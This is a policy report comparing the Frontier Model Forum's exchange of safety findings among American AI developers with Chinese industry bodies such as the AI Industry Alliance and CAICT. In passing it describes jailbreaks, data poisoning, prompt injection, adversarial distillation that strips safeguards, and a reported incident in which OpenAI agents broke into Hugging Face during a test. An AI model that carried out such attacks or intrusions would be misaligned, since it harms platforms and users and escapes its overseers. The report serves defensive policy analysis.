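# Chinese AI industry safety bodies as possible counterparts to the Frontier Model Forum

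## How the Frontier Model Forum exchanges safety findings

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an American industry non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange findings about the safety and security of their frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese companies also build large general-purpose models, but none belongs to the FMF, and China has no body with the same stated purpose. Several Chinese arrangements come close, including a consortium guided by the industry ministry and a network of research institutions. Whether any of them could serve as a counterpart depends on what the FMF does, which is narrower than its name suggests.

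The practical question behind the comparison is whether a developer or government in one country could learn about a danger that a developer in the other country finds in its own models.

Incident findings would have to cross the border. An incident finding is whatever a developer or evaluator learns from a harmful or unexpected event, a flaw or a dangerous capability in a model. The event may be public, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It may also be a laboratory result unknown outside the company, such as a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The finding includes how to reproduce the problem, which other models might share it and what fixed it.

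### Sharing, reporting and response

A company can pass on a finding in more than one way, and people often use the names for these ways interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes three activities by their timing, direction and participants.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
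|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing, usually ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Parties | Developers, researchers, governments | Developers, regulators, oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |
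| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

A company's testers might find that presenting a hazardous question as fiction gets the model to give an answer it should refuse. If the company tells safety researchers at rival firms so that they can check their own models, it is sharing information. If someone later uses the trick to do harm, and a law makes that kind of harm reportable, the company must notify the authority named in the law, which is incident reporting. Incident response includes closing the user's account, repairing the model and working out how far the damage went. The company's technical, legal and security staff lead that work, and they may call in forensic consultants, outside lawyers or government agencies.

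Unlike reporting, which is normally a legal duty, sharing depends on trust. The FMF argues that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear that candour will lead to a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for their competitors. It warns in particular against forums where participation triggers a duty to report, since companies would then have good reason to withhold information. It also wants voluntary channels to handle near misses, anomalies and early signs of trouble that fall below the legal threshold for reporting. The argument suits the FMF's members, who would be subject to broad reporting duties, but it is still a reasonable account of how companies behave when disclosure is risky, and it is not specific to American companies.

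In its slides of the same title (2026), prepared for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop two days after the brief, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) states that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. A Chinese rule requiring developers to notify a ministry would therefore not by itself create a counterpart to the FMF, even if the notices contained exactly the same facts that FMF members share. Other developers would learn those facts only if the ministry chose to pass them on.

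### Members and the conditions for joining

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, according to the Forum's list of publications. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, which they defined as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition would limit membership to whichever organisation had the most capable model at any given time.

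The FMF has since adopted a broader definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, based on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore qualify even if its model is well behind today's leader. The FMF says it chose the broader definition to include more of those who could contribute to its work.

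Besides capability, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. The company must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that these reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must support outside evaluations and independent research. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and activities and help pay for the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

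None of these conditions mentions nationality, so on paper a Chinese developer with a strong enough model could apply. The safety documents might be a harder requirement to meet than the benchmarks. All six members have published a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for handling dangerous capabilities that have not yet emerged. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its report series on these frameworks that more than a dozen companies have published one after signing the Seoul commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies announced at a summit in May 2024. The signatories include Chinese companies, so this condition is at least related to promises that some Chinese developers have already made.

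The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business leagues, and it does not lobby. Member firms fund it through fees, and an operating board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. A new member's direct competitors would therefore hold the board seats and read whatever it chose to disclose.

### The agreement of March 2025

The founders gave the FMF a mandate to build trusted, secure ways of exchanging AI safety information among companies, governments and others with a stake in it. Its members reached an agreement to do so twenty months later. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, reports that the FMF had spent the past year working with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could exchange and put legal protections in place. This was slow for six companies under one legal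 system, most of which had already said publicly that they wanted to share information.

The agreement is voluntary. *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole's testimony to a US House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, calls it a "side agreement" that all the members are party to. The agreement covers three kinds of information.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses and exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The standard example is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Another example is data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupt material in a model's training data.

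Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A firm shares what it knows about the attackers and their methods. It might send the other firms a cyber-threat indicator, such as a network address from which an intruder has tried to reach its systems.

Capabilities of concern are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, conducting offensive cyber operations, and acting autonomously. A firm can find such a capability even if nobody has attacked or misused anything. In one public example, Meserole testified that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, which tests whether an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws on its own. Companies can use the private channel to share similar results they would rather not publish.

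The categories are related because a recipient needs to know about both the flaw and the model's capabilities to judge the danger. A jailbreak that is only embarrassing in a weak model is a security problem in one that can plan a cyberattack.

The FMF deliberately limits the exchange to risks that it considers distinctive to frontier models and leaves more general AI problems to other channels. It says that a short list of risks lets it bring together the teams inside each firm that work on them, so those teams receive material they can act on.

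The Forum limits how firms may use shared information as well as what they may share. The issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted purposes. Five concern defence against attackers: detecting threats, monitoring for misuse, assessing vulnerabilities in a firm's own systems, improving safeguards and preparing responses to incidents. The others are safety evaluations, safety research, internal safety guidance and the safe development of models. The list does not include making a model more capable or competitive, though the distinction between that and safe development can be narrow. For example, a firm that receives a collection of jailbreaks may use it to generate artificial training data for its own model, provided that it does so to close a known safety gap. Such limits probably matter more among rivals than among, say, hospitals, because almost anything that one AI developer learns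 about another's model has some commercial value.

### How a finding moves, and what has moved

The FMF has published an outline of its sharing process but very little about how it works day to day. Its various accounts suggest roughly the following sequence. A firm chooses, without any obligation, to share something it thinks the others should know. The information must fall within one of the three categories. It then passes through a private channel, for which the FMF has built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure. This infrastructure is meant to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law (the law against collusion between competitors). Safety and security teams at the other firms receive the information and may use it for the permitted purposes.

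The FMF's role as a go-between is clearer in an earlier, simpler practice. Before the agreement, Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and OpenAI published reports on how malicious actors were using its models. The FMF arranged for the researchers' counterparts at other firms to be notified of these publications and briefed on the main lessons. The FMF does not say when this happened, so it is unclear how much of a head start the other firms had over the public.

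The FMF's main statement about results is a progress update of 16 February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In it, the FMF reports that members have exchanged information in the agreed categories, and it mentions security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository of jailbreaks is more useful than a description of them because a firm can run the whole collection against its own model and see which ones work. Members have also used the agreement to prepare joint material on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The material includes guidance on how models should answer and sets of test questions to check whether they do. In the May 2026 brief, the FMF adds that shared information has led to concrete safety and security improvements across the member firms.

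### What outsiders cannot check

The Frontier Model Forum is making these claims about its own success, and the companies whose conduct is in question fund and oversee it. The claims may still be true, but the public therefore has to take them largely on trust. The Forum's standing page on the exchange, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three documents: the announcement of March 2025, the progress update and the issue brief. They don't give the number of findings exchanged, follow a particular case from discovery to repair, or indicate which firms contribute and which mostly receive. They describe the agreement's scope and permitted uses but don't include its text.

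The most important gap is that a firm can find a serious flaw and tell nobody without breaking any promise an outsider could point to, because the agreement is voluntary. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the firms shared everything important in a given year or only what was convenient. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help anyone who wanted to use them. Totals by category, or old cases with the details removed, would reveal fairly little, but the FMF has not included them in its updates.

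A second uncertainty is what recipients do with a finding. The experience of researchers outside the companies offers an indirect hint. Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, tests models for many frontier developers before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which he wrote with co-authors, reports that developers listen but dispute how severe a problem is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act on any given finding. It adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Developers may give more weight to a warning from a fellow FMF member than to one from an outsider, but it is not clear that they are any more obliged to act on it.

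In November 2026 the FMF took a step toward resolving the dispute over severity by proposing a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale grades a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scale is modeled on CVSS, the scoring system that security professionals use to rank flaws in ordinary software. If developers adopt it, two firms could at least mean the same thing by a "severe" jailbreak. If the scale is published, people outside the FMF, including Chinese developers, could also use it to grade their own findings without joining any organization.

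Three members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning a separate body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch a safety standards organisation, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Setting and enforcing standards is different from sharing findings between firms, so the plan does not obviously replace the FMF's exchange, but it could put some outside pressure on what firms do with the findings they receive.

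### The dispute over copied models

The fullest outside account of the exchange in use concerns Chinese companies. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three firms were sharing information through the FMF to detect Chinese competitors extracting results from their models. In the longer version that Hindustan Times carried as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI confirms that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF decline to comment. It is therefore reasonably certain that the effort exists, but its extent is unclear.

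In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model, so that the student acquires much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Much of this is ordinary engineering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* treats distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence, and credits it with making small, cheap models possible. It calls distillation adversarial when someone gains covert or indirect access to a model and trains on its outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

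The safety argument against the practice is that a student model trained on a teacher model's good answers in chemistry or programming learns the skill, but not necessarily the teacher's habit of refusing dangerous requests. It also does not acquire the monitoring systems that the original developer runs around the teacher. The FMF gives the example of a copied model that keeps strong coding skills but has learned little, if any, of the safety training. How closely the copy matches the original depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

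In *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Maldonado recounts Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated 16 million interactions with its Claude model, or fewer than 700 per account. That same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Volumes like those Anthropic reported help explain why firms might pool evidence. Every method in the FMF's brief also has innocent uses, which the brief acknowledges makes detection hard. A campaign that spreads its requests over many accounts and several providers may look suspicious only when the providers share what they have seen.

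Commercial interests are involved throughout the dispute. The Bloomberg report cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in annual profit, and it notes that most Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them cheaply. Meserole presented the matter to Congress as a security problem. He argued that foreign rivals could use copied capabilities to speed up their own development, and that state-linked actors could then use the results against the United States. If the copier releases the model openly, malicious actors of every kind can use it without any safeguards. Both concerns can be sincere, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the material shared through the FMF serves safety and how much protects revenue.

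The accusation has official backing in Washington. According to the Institute for Law & AI, in April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum warning of industrial-scale campaigns by Chinese entities, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The institute itself objects, however, that discussions of distillation often assume it is a form of theft. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai refers to "so-called" adversarial distillation and describes the work within the FMF as an effort to curb Chinese competitors. It observes that one of the American announcements on the subject also defended export controls on AI chips.

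Some evidence comes from sources other than the complaining companies. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) finds that Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 describe distillation in detail, including adversarial distillation. This supports the general claim that the practice is widespread in China, but it does not establish what any particular company did to any particular American model.

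Exchange with China would be awkward because the FMF is partly a defence against the companies it would have to talk to. None of the agreement's three categories names distillation. The closest is threats, which refers to unauthorised access and the actors behind it. Information about how a firm recognises a copier is useful only while the copier lacks it. If a Chinese developer joined the exchange, or received its contents through a sister organisation, it might learn how the American firms try to detect companies like itself.

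Yet the dispute also strengthens the case for sharing certain findings. If the American companies are right that some Chinese models have inherited abilities from American ones without the safeguards, then a dangerous capability that Anthropic or OpenAI discovers in a teacher model may well be present in the student. The Chinese developer is best placed to test for it before releasing the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. American firms could share a finding about help with biological weapons, for example, without revealing how they detect copying. The two kinds of information could in principle go through separate channels, though that will be hard to arrange between parties that accuse each other of theft.

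### Five functions of a counterpart

Apart from the distillation work, the FMF's exchange depends on five parts: members who build frontier models, an agreed scope, a protected channel, legal cover, and authority to pass findings outside the group. Each does a job that any counterpart would also have to do. These criteria are this report's own, and neither the FMF nor any Chinese organisation has adopted them. Because they are based on an American business league, they could easily favour American forms, so they cover the jobs and not the type of institution. If a ministry can give Chinese companies the legal assurance that private lawyers gave the FMF's members, that should count in full.

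Membership comes first because developers hold most of the findings and only they can repair the models. A body of professors and standards officials can write good guidance, but it cannot fix a flaw in a commercial model and may not even hear of it. The FMF relies on contact between the teams that do the safety work, so a list of company names on a website is not enough to meet this condition.

With an agreed scope, those teams know what to send. According to the FMF, a vague mandate can fail in two opposite ways. Participants may send each other too much material of little value, or an important finding may reach nobody because nobody was responsible for receiving it. To address this, the FMF specifies three categories of information and nine permitted uses. Exchange between bodies in two countries also requires their scopes to overlap. If one body dealt with biological and cyber risks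 and the other mainly with fraud or unlawful content, both could be working well and still have little to exchange.

The FMF shares findings through a private channel with confidentiality rules. The channel needs this protection because a working jailbreak is a set of instructions for misuse, and a description of a model's weaknesses would interest its developer's competitors. Conferences, public databases and joint declarations may do a lot of good, but a careful company would not share its most sensitive findings through any of them.

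Legal cover is the assurance that a firm will not suffer for sharing information. The FMF took about a year to arrange this among its own members, and the work is unfinished. In June 2026, more than a year after the agreement, Meserole was still asking Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public. He adds in a footnote to the full text, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), that guidance on adversarial distillation would be especially valuable. Legal cover is already uncertain among six American firms, and including a Chinese recipient would make it more uncertain.

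The fifth function, authority to pass findings outside, is where the FMF is weakest. Its founding mandate mentions governments and other interested parties, but the March 2025 agreement confined the exchange to member firms. Individual developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. In February 2026 the FMF announced that it intended to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies, and in May it wrote of exploring suitable exchanges with government partners. It did not specify in either document whether Chinese companies could be included, or who inside the FMF could authorize sending a member's finding abroad. Even with the right members, a sensible scope, a secure channel and full legal protection at home, a Chinese body might have no one authorized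 to answer a message from the FMF, and the FMF would currently have much the same difficulty sending one.

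## The AI Industry Alliance and its safety commitments

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), is the Chinese body whose companies most resemble the Frontier Model Forum's members. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release and prepare for security incidents, but did not commit to sharing their findings with one another.

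### Who runs the alliance

The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is the alliance's secretary-general. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) even calls the alliance a part of CAICT.

CAICT also drafted the commitments, according to its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a research report on AI safety governance published in January 2026. The Chinese companies signed a text written by an institute under a ministry, whereas the FMF's member firms worked out their agreement themselves.

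The alliance's secretariat, CAICT, also does technical work. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, safety evaluations and corporate safety commitments. Through the alliance, CAICT and more than 30 other organisations run a test series called the AI Safety Benchmark. CAICT says it contains over a million test items and uses more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, which hides instructions to a model inside other text. CAICT therefore learns directly how Chinese models fail, even if their developers don't report it.

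A voluntary pledge from the alliance can carry more official weight than its wording suggests. Singer (2025) describes an earlier case in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In 2019 and 2020, CAICT officials led working groups of the alliance, which issued recommendations and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge. According to Singer, the recommendations became the foundation for Chinese regulations on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online.

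Companies that signed in 2024 therefore had some reason to see the commitments as a possible draft of future rules. Singer says only that the alliance's backing "could foreshadow" policy, and a single precedent doesn't support a much stronger claim. Still, a Chinese company that ignored the commitments would be ignoring a body close to one of its regulators, not just a trade association.

### The six commitments

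AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has an unofficial English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The document contains six commitments, each a short paragraph of promises.

Under the first commitment, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety and security and sets up a specialised team to assess risks. It defines "realistic" safety baselines, takes suitable precautions when it releases a model openly, and manages risk throughout development and use. China Mobile, one of the signatories, has since issued internal guidance on AI risks in its infrastructure and services, which CAICT presents as an example. Because each company sets its own baselines, two signatories could choose very different ones and both meet the commitment.

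Under the second commitment, companies have specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are mostly fields in which customers use the models. The list doesn't include weapons or cyberattacks, so a company could meet this commitment without checking whether its model helps someone make a pathogen.

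The third commitment covers data security. Companies promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and stop their models from leaking it. They also promise to detect data poisoning and deal with it promptly. A signatory need only clean up its own data, even though other developers may have collected the same corrupted pages from the internet.

The fourth commitment addresses incidents most directly. It covers infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware that AI systems run on. Companies promise to monitor it, run regular penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), and "identify and report" weaknesses. They must also have a response mechanism with emergency procedures, clearly assigned responsibilities and a plan for improvements after an incident.

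CAICT's January 2026 report gives an example of such a weakness. When people installed DeepSeek's models on their own machines with Ollama, a popular tool for this purpose, the tool left a network port open by default and required no password. An outsider could use the port to steal data, feed the system false information or shut it down. Such a flaw affects everyone who uses the tool, and a national cybersecurity centre issued a public warning about this one.

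The commitment does not specify who a company should report to, and neither does the Chinese wording, which the alliance kept unchanged in its 2025 revision. The recipient could be the company's own management, a supplier or a ministry. In the FMF's terms, most of the commitment is about incident response, and the part about reporting is incomplete. It is also unclear whether the commitment would apply when the infrastructure works properly but the model itself does something dangerous.

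The fifth commitment asks companies to disclose how they govern safety and to tell the public what their models can do, what uses they suit, and what their limits and risks are. A model's documentation or service agreement would give users this kind of information. A competitor's safety team would find little in it to act on.

In the sixth commitment, companies promise to research frontier risks, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots or other machines), and to share the findings with the public. This is the only part of the text under which one developer might learn of a danger from another, and it would learn only from those public findings.

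Published findings can still reach companies in other countries. In August 2025, researchers from Tsinghua University, working with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the signatory Ant Group, published a study of the Chinese vocabulary built into OpenAI's GPT models. According to CAICT's summary, contamination from polluted training data reached 46.6 percent, and the polluted vocabulary carried over into GPT-5. A Chinese company had helped find a flaw in an American model, and OpenAI could read about it without any agreement between the two countries. But nobody could responsibly publish a working method for extracting weapons advice from a model.

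None of the six commitments sets up a private exchange of information among the signatories. The commitments don't specify which findings to share, set rules on confidentiality or require one company to warn another.

### The signatories

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) dates the signing to 24 December 2024. The AGORA translation lists the companies under their registered names, some of which are hard to recognise. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". The first seventeen signatories, under their familiar names, were:

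| Type of company | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) |
| Newer model developers | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) |
| Older AI companies | 4Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Telecoms and security | 360, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary |

By July 2025 five more companies had joined, bringing the total to 22. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) identifies the five as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. CAICT gave the same total in January 2026. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report 2026 still refers to voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies, the earlier total.

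Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and StepFun, which all develop large models, are not among the 22. Moonshot's absence matters most because the same international report, according to China Daily, cites its Kimi models, along with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, as evidence that open-weight models have in some cases come within a year of the leading closed ones. StepFun's absence is harder to attribute to indifference to safety, because its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a scientists' statement in Shanghai in July 2025 warning that advanced AI might escape human control.

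The five additions broadened the list but did not include another leading model developer. Security firms and phone makers can contribute because they see attacks on AI products in use. But they can't repair a flaw in another company's model, and the developer may hesitate to tell them about it.

### What the companies disclosed

According to Concordia AI's newsletter, CAICT soon asked the signatories to provide details by 15 March 2025 of how they organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their risk assessment methods, and referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are frontier AI frameworks, so CAICT was at least pointing Chinese companies toward questions about dangerous capabilities that the commitments barely address.

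Eighteen companies made disclosures in July 2025, and CAICT and the alliance published 43 practices on a new website. CAICT reports that the practices cover the structure of safety teams, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. This is more follow-up than many voluntary pledges receive, but it is still far from an exchange of incident findings. Knowing that a company has an emergency procedure helps outsiders judge the company, but other developers can't learn about a particular fault from it.

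Concordia AI found the published material relatively generic, with brief summaries of common practices and little insight into any one company. This criticism deserves some weight because Concordia AI works closely with Chinese institutions and generally presents their safety efforts sympathetically. CAICT itself regards verification as incomplete and proposes tests to confirm, among other things, that companies' disclosures are true.

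Outside reviewers have found similar gaps. *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the American non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, placed Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, along with Meta and xAI, in a group with major gaps in their disclosure of risk assessments and in the completeness of their safety frameworks. The institute credited Zhipu with indicating that it was developing a plan for existential risks. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the French developer Mistral did not answer the institute's survey for the next edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

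The index is based largely on public documents, so a company would get no credit for what it told CAICT privately. But the fifth commitment is about openness to all stakeholders, and at least three of the most important signatories did poorly by that standard.

### The Framework of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu presented a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, hosted the session. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government-affiliated think tank joined Yu in releasing it. The framework's opening lines list CnAISDA's members as the initiators and CAICT as the lead organisation.

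The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. The revised sixth asks companies to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields, and to prevent such abuse in high-risk scenarios. CAICT does not define these fields or scenarios, but Yu partly did so at the same session when, according to Concordia AI, he warned that people could misuse advanced AI in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. FMF members exchange findings on AI capabilities of concern in these domains, among others. Yu's remarks are weaker evidence than the text of the commitment, but he heads the body that is supposed to put it into practice.

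The 2025 revision also removed a reference to loss of control. The 2024 version mentioned AI agents, embodied intelligence and "uncontrollable elements" within them, while the 2025 version refers to abuse (滥用), which implies a human wrongdoer. Concordia AI judges that the new text puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety. That is fair for misuse, but the 2024 wording was more explicit about loss of control.

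A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. Companies promise to join global dialogues on AI safety and to help exchange experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They also promise public education and training to narrow the gap in access to AI skills. In the English version, companies promise to contribute "to the exchange of experiences and best practices", while the Chinese version uses a plainer verb, 共享, "to share". Both versions cover general lessons, such as how to organise a red team. The commitment doesn't oblige a company to disclose a flaw in a named model, which would be more specific and more damaging to the developer.

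The wording gives Chinese companies some domestic justification for discussing risk assessment with foreign counterparts. An engineer at Alibaba or Zhipu, for example, could cite a text that CAICT itself promotes. This may matter a good deal because companies there watch for official signals, but the Framework does not override any law on what may leave the country.

### Whether DeepSeek stayed out

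The Framework has led to a dispute about DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up. In AI Frontiers in October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues treated the Framework as a second round of commitments and reported that some key companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from it. If they are right, DeepSeek signed in 2024 but declined to renew its commitments just as the text began to focus on frontier risks.

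A reader commenting beneath the article called this highly misleading. According to the reader, the so-called second round was the alliance's plan for future work, which is why companies had not signed it. The reader added that it came out right after DeepSeek and others had disclosed how they were carrying out the original commitments.

The documents support parts of both accounts. The Framework consists of seven numbered commitments and a promise to treat them as a code of conduct, in nearly the same form as the text that companies signed in 2024, so it doesn't look like a work plan. But CAICT's announcement doesn't list any companies that signed it, and the CnAISDA members in whose name it appeared were universities, laboratories and think tanks. CAICT said it would work with "the signing companies" (签署企业) on the next steps, which most naturally means those that had already signed the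 commitments. In January 2026, CAICT still counted 22 signatories to the 2024 text and mentioned the Framework separately, without a count.

There is no published list of Framework signatories from which DeepSeek is missing. Elmgren and colleagues may have had information from other sources, and DeepSeek may have kept its distance for unstated reasons. CAICT's report also does not confirm the claim that DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures, since it gives the number of companies without naming all of them. On the available evidence, DeepSeek signed the 2024 commitments, but its position on the 2025 additions is unknown. Its supposed withdrawal is therefore too uncertain to support an argument about Chinese attitudes to safety.

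### CAICT's own account of the missing exchange

In the January 2026 report, CAICT, the alliance's secretariat, writes that a sharing mechanism is "not yet established" (共享机制尚未建立). This is the clearest evidence on whether the alliance works like the FMF. Data on vulnerabilities, lessons from typical cases and technical defences remain scattered among companies, and the industry has no common platform for sharing them, so most companies that run into a risk struggle to learn from others that have already faced it.

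A second problem, according to CAICT, is that Chinese companies have no agreed procedure for reporting, assessing and repairing a flaw once it is discovered, and their own procedures differ widely. It says some risks continue to spread because companies assess them too late or repair them incompletely. CAICT does not mention a working exchange among members here, though an organisation that had one would have every reason to.

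In the same report, CAICT presents the FMF as an example, writing that its members have worked out how to disclose vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities and that they share red-teaming cases in a "semi-public" form. This description is out of date because its source is a Microsoft post from October 2023, seventeen months before the FMF's sharing agreement. It still shows that the alliance's secretariat knows of the American arrangement and considers something like it desirable.

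CAICT is also building a specialised database of AI vulnerabilities. It says that security companies and "white hats", hackers who look for flaws in order to get them fixed, will have standard ways to submit what they find and have its value assessed. If a hacker reported that a malicious web page could take over an AI shopping agent, for example, someone would have to warn the agent's developer, and then other developers whose agents might share the weakness, before the method became public. In its brief description of the database, CAICT does not say who would be warned or in what order.

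Even so, the database is the most promising part of the Chinese arrangement. It deals with specific flaws, which the July disclosures do not, and it has an institution with technical staff at its centre. If CAICT gave the developers' safety teams confidential access and the developers contributed their own findings, the database would come close to matching one of the FMF's three categories. Model capabilities would be harder to include, because a model's ability to help design a pathogen is not a software bug, and a security company probing the model from outside may never discover it.

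### The alliance and the five functions

The alliance compares best with the FMF on membership. Its signatories include most of the Chinese companies that build powerful general-purpose models. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI have also signed the Seoul commitments, the last two in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Every signatory has promised to name a person in charge of safety, so CAICT should be able to find the right contact at each company, but these people may not talk to one another. The 22 companies are so different that they would probably need a smaller group for an exchange, and they would have to bring in Moonshot.

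The alliance's scope is much broader than the FMF's and less settled. CAICT's safety benchmark initially covered content, data security and ethics. A 2025 revision added a frontier category, but much of CAICT's work concerns ordinary failings such as false answers and unlabelled AI-generated images. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese authorities also still concentrate more on information security and on whether AI output complies with content rules than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

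A common vocabulary can hide this difference. Singer saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers in the 2024 commitments. But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, and officials can apply it to politically unwelcome speech as readily as to a bioweapon. An exchange with American companies would need to cover far fewer topics. The Asia Society's account suggests cyber, biological and chemical threats, where it considers joint work against malicious actors more viable than proposals about loss of control. Those fields also fall within the FMF's categories.

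CAICT has admitted that the industry lacks a sharing mechanism, and there is little else to assess about a protected channel. The disclosure website is public, and CAICT has not published confidentiality rules for the vulnerability database. Developers have some contact with CAICT through testing and the requests of early 2025, but in these each company deals only with the secretariat.

Legal protection for sharing findings is equally undeveloped. The alliance's closeness to the state could help, because MIIT might reassure companies that they could share findings without penalty, perhaps more quickly than American lawyers could. It could also hurt, because MIIT's think tank would receive the findings, which could make companies less candid. Given the precedent of 2019 and 2020, a company might reasonably fear that problems it described in confidence would become the basis for new rules.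 An assurance from MIIT also might not bind the Cyberspace Administration of China, a separate body that Concordia AI calls the country's top AI regulator.

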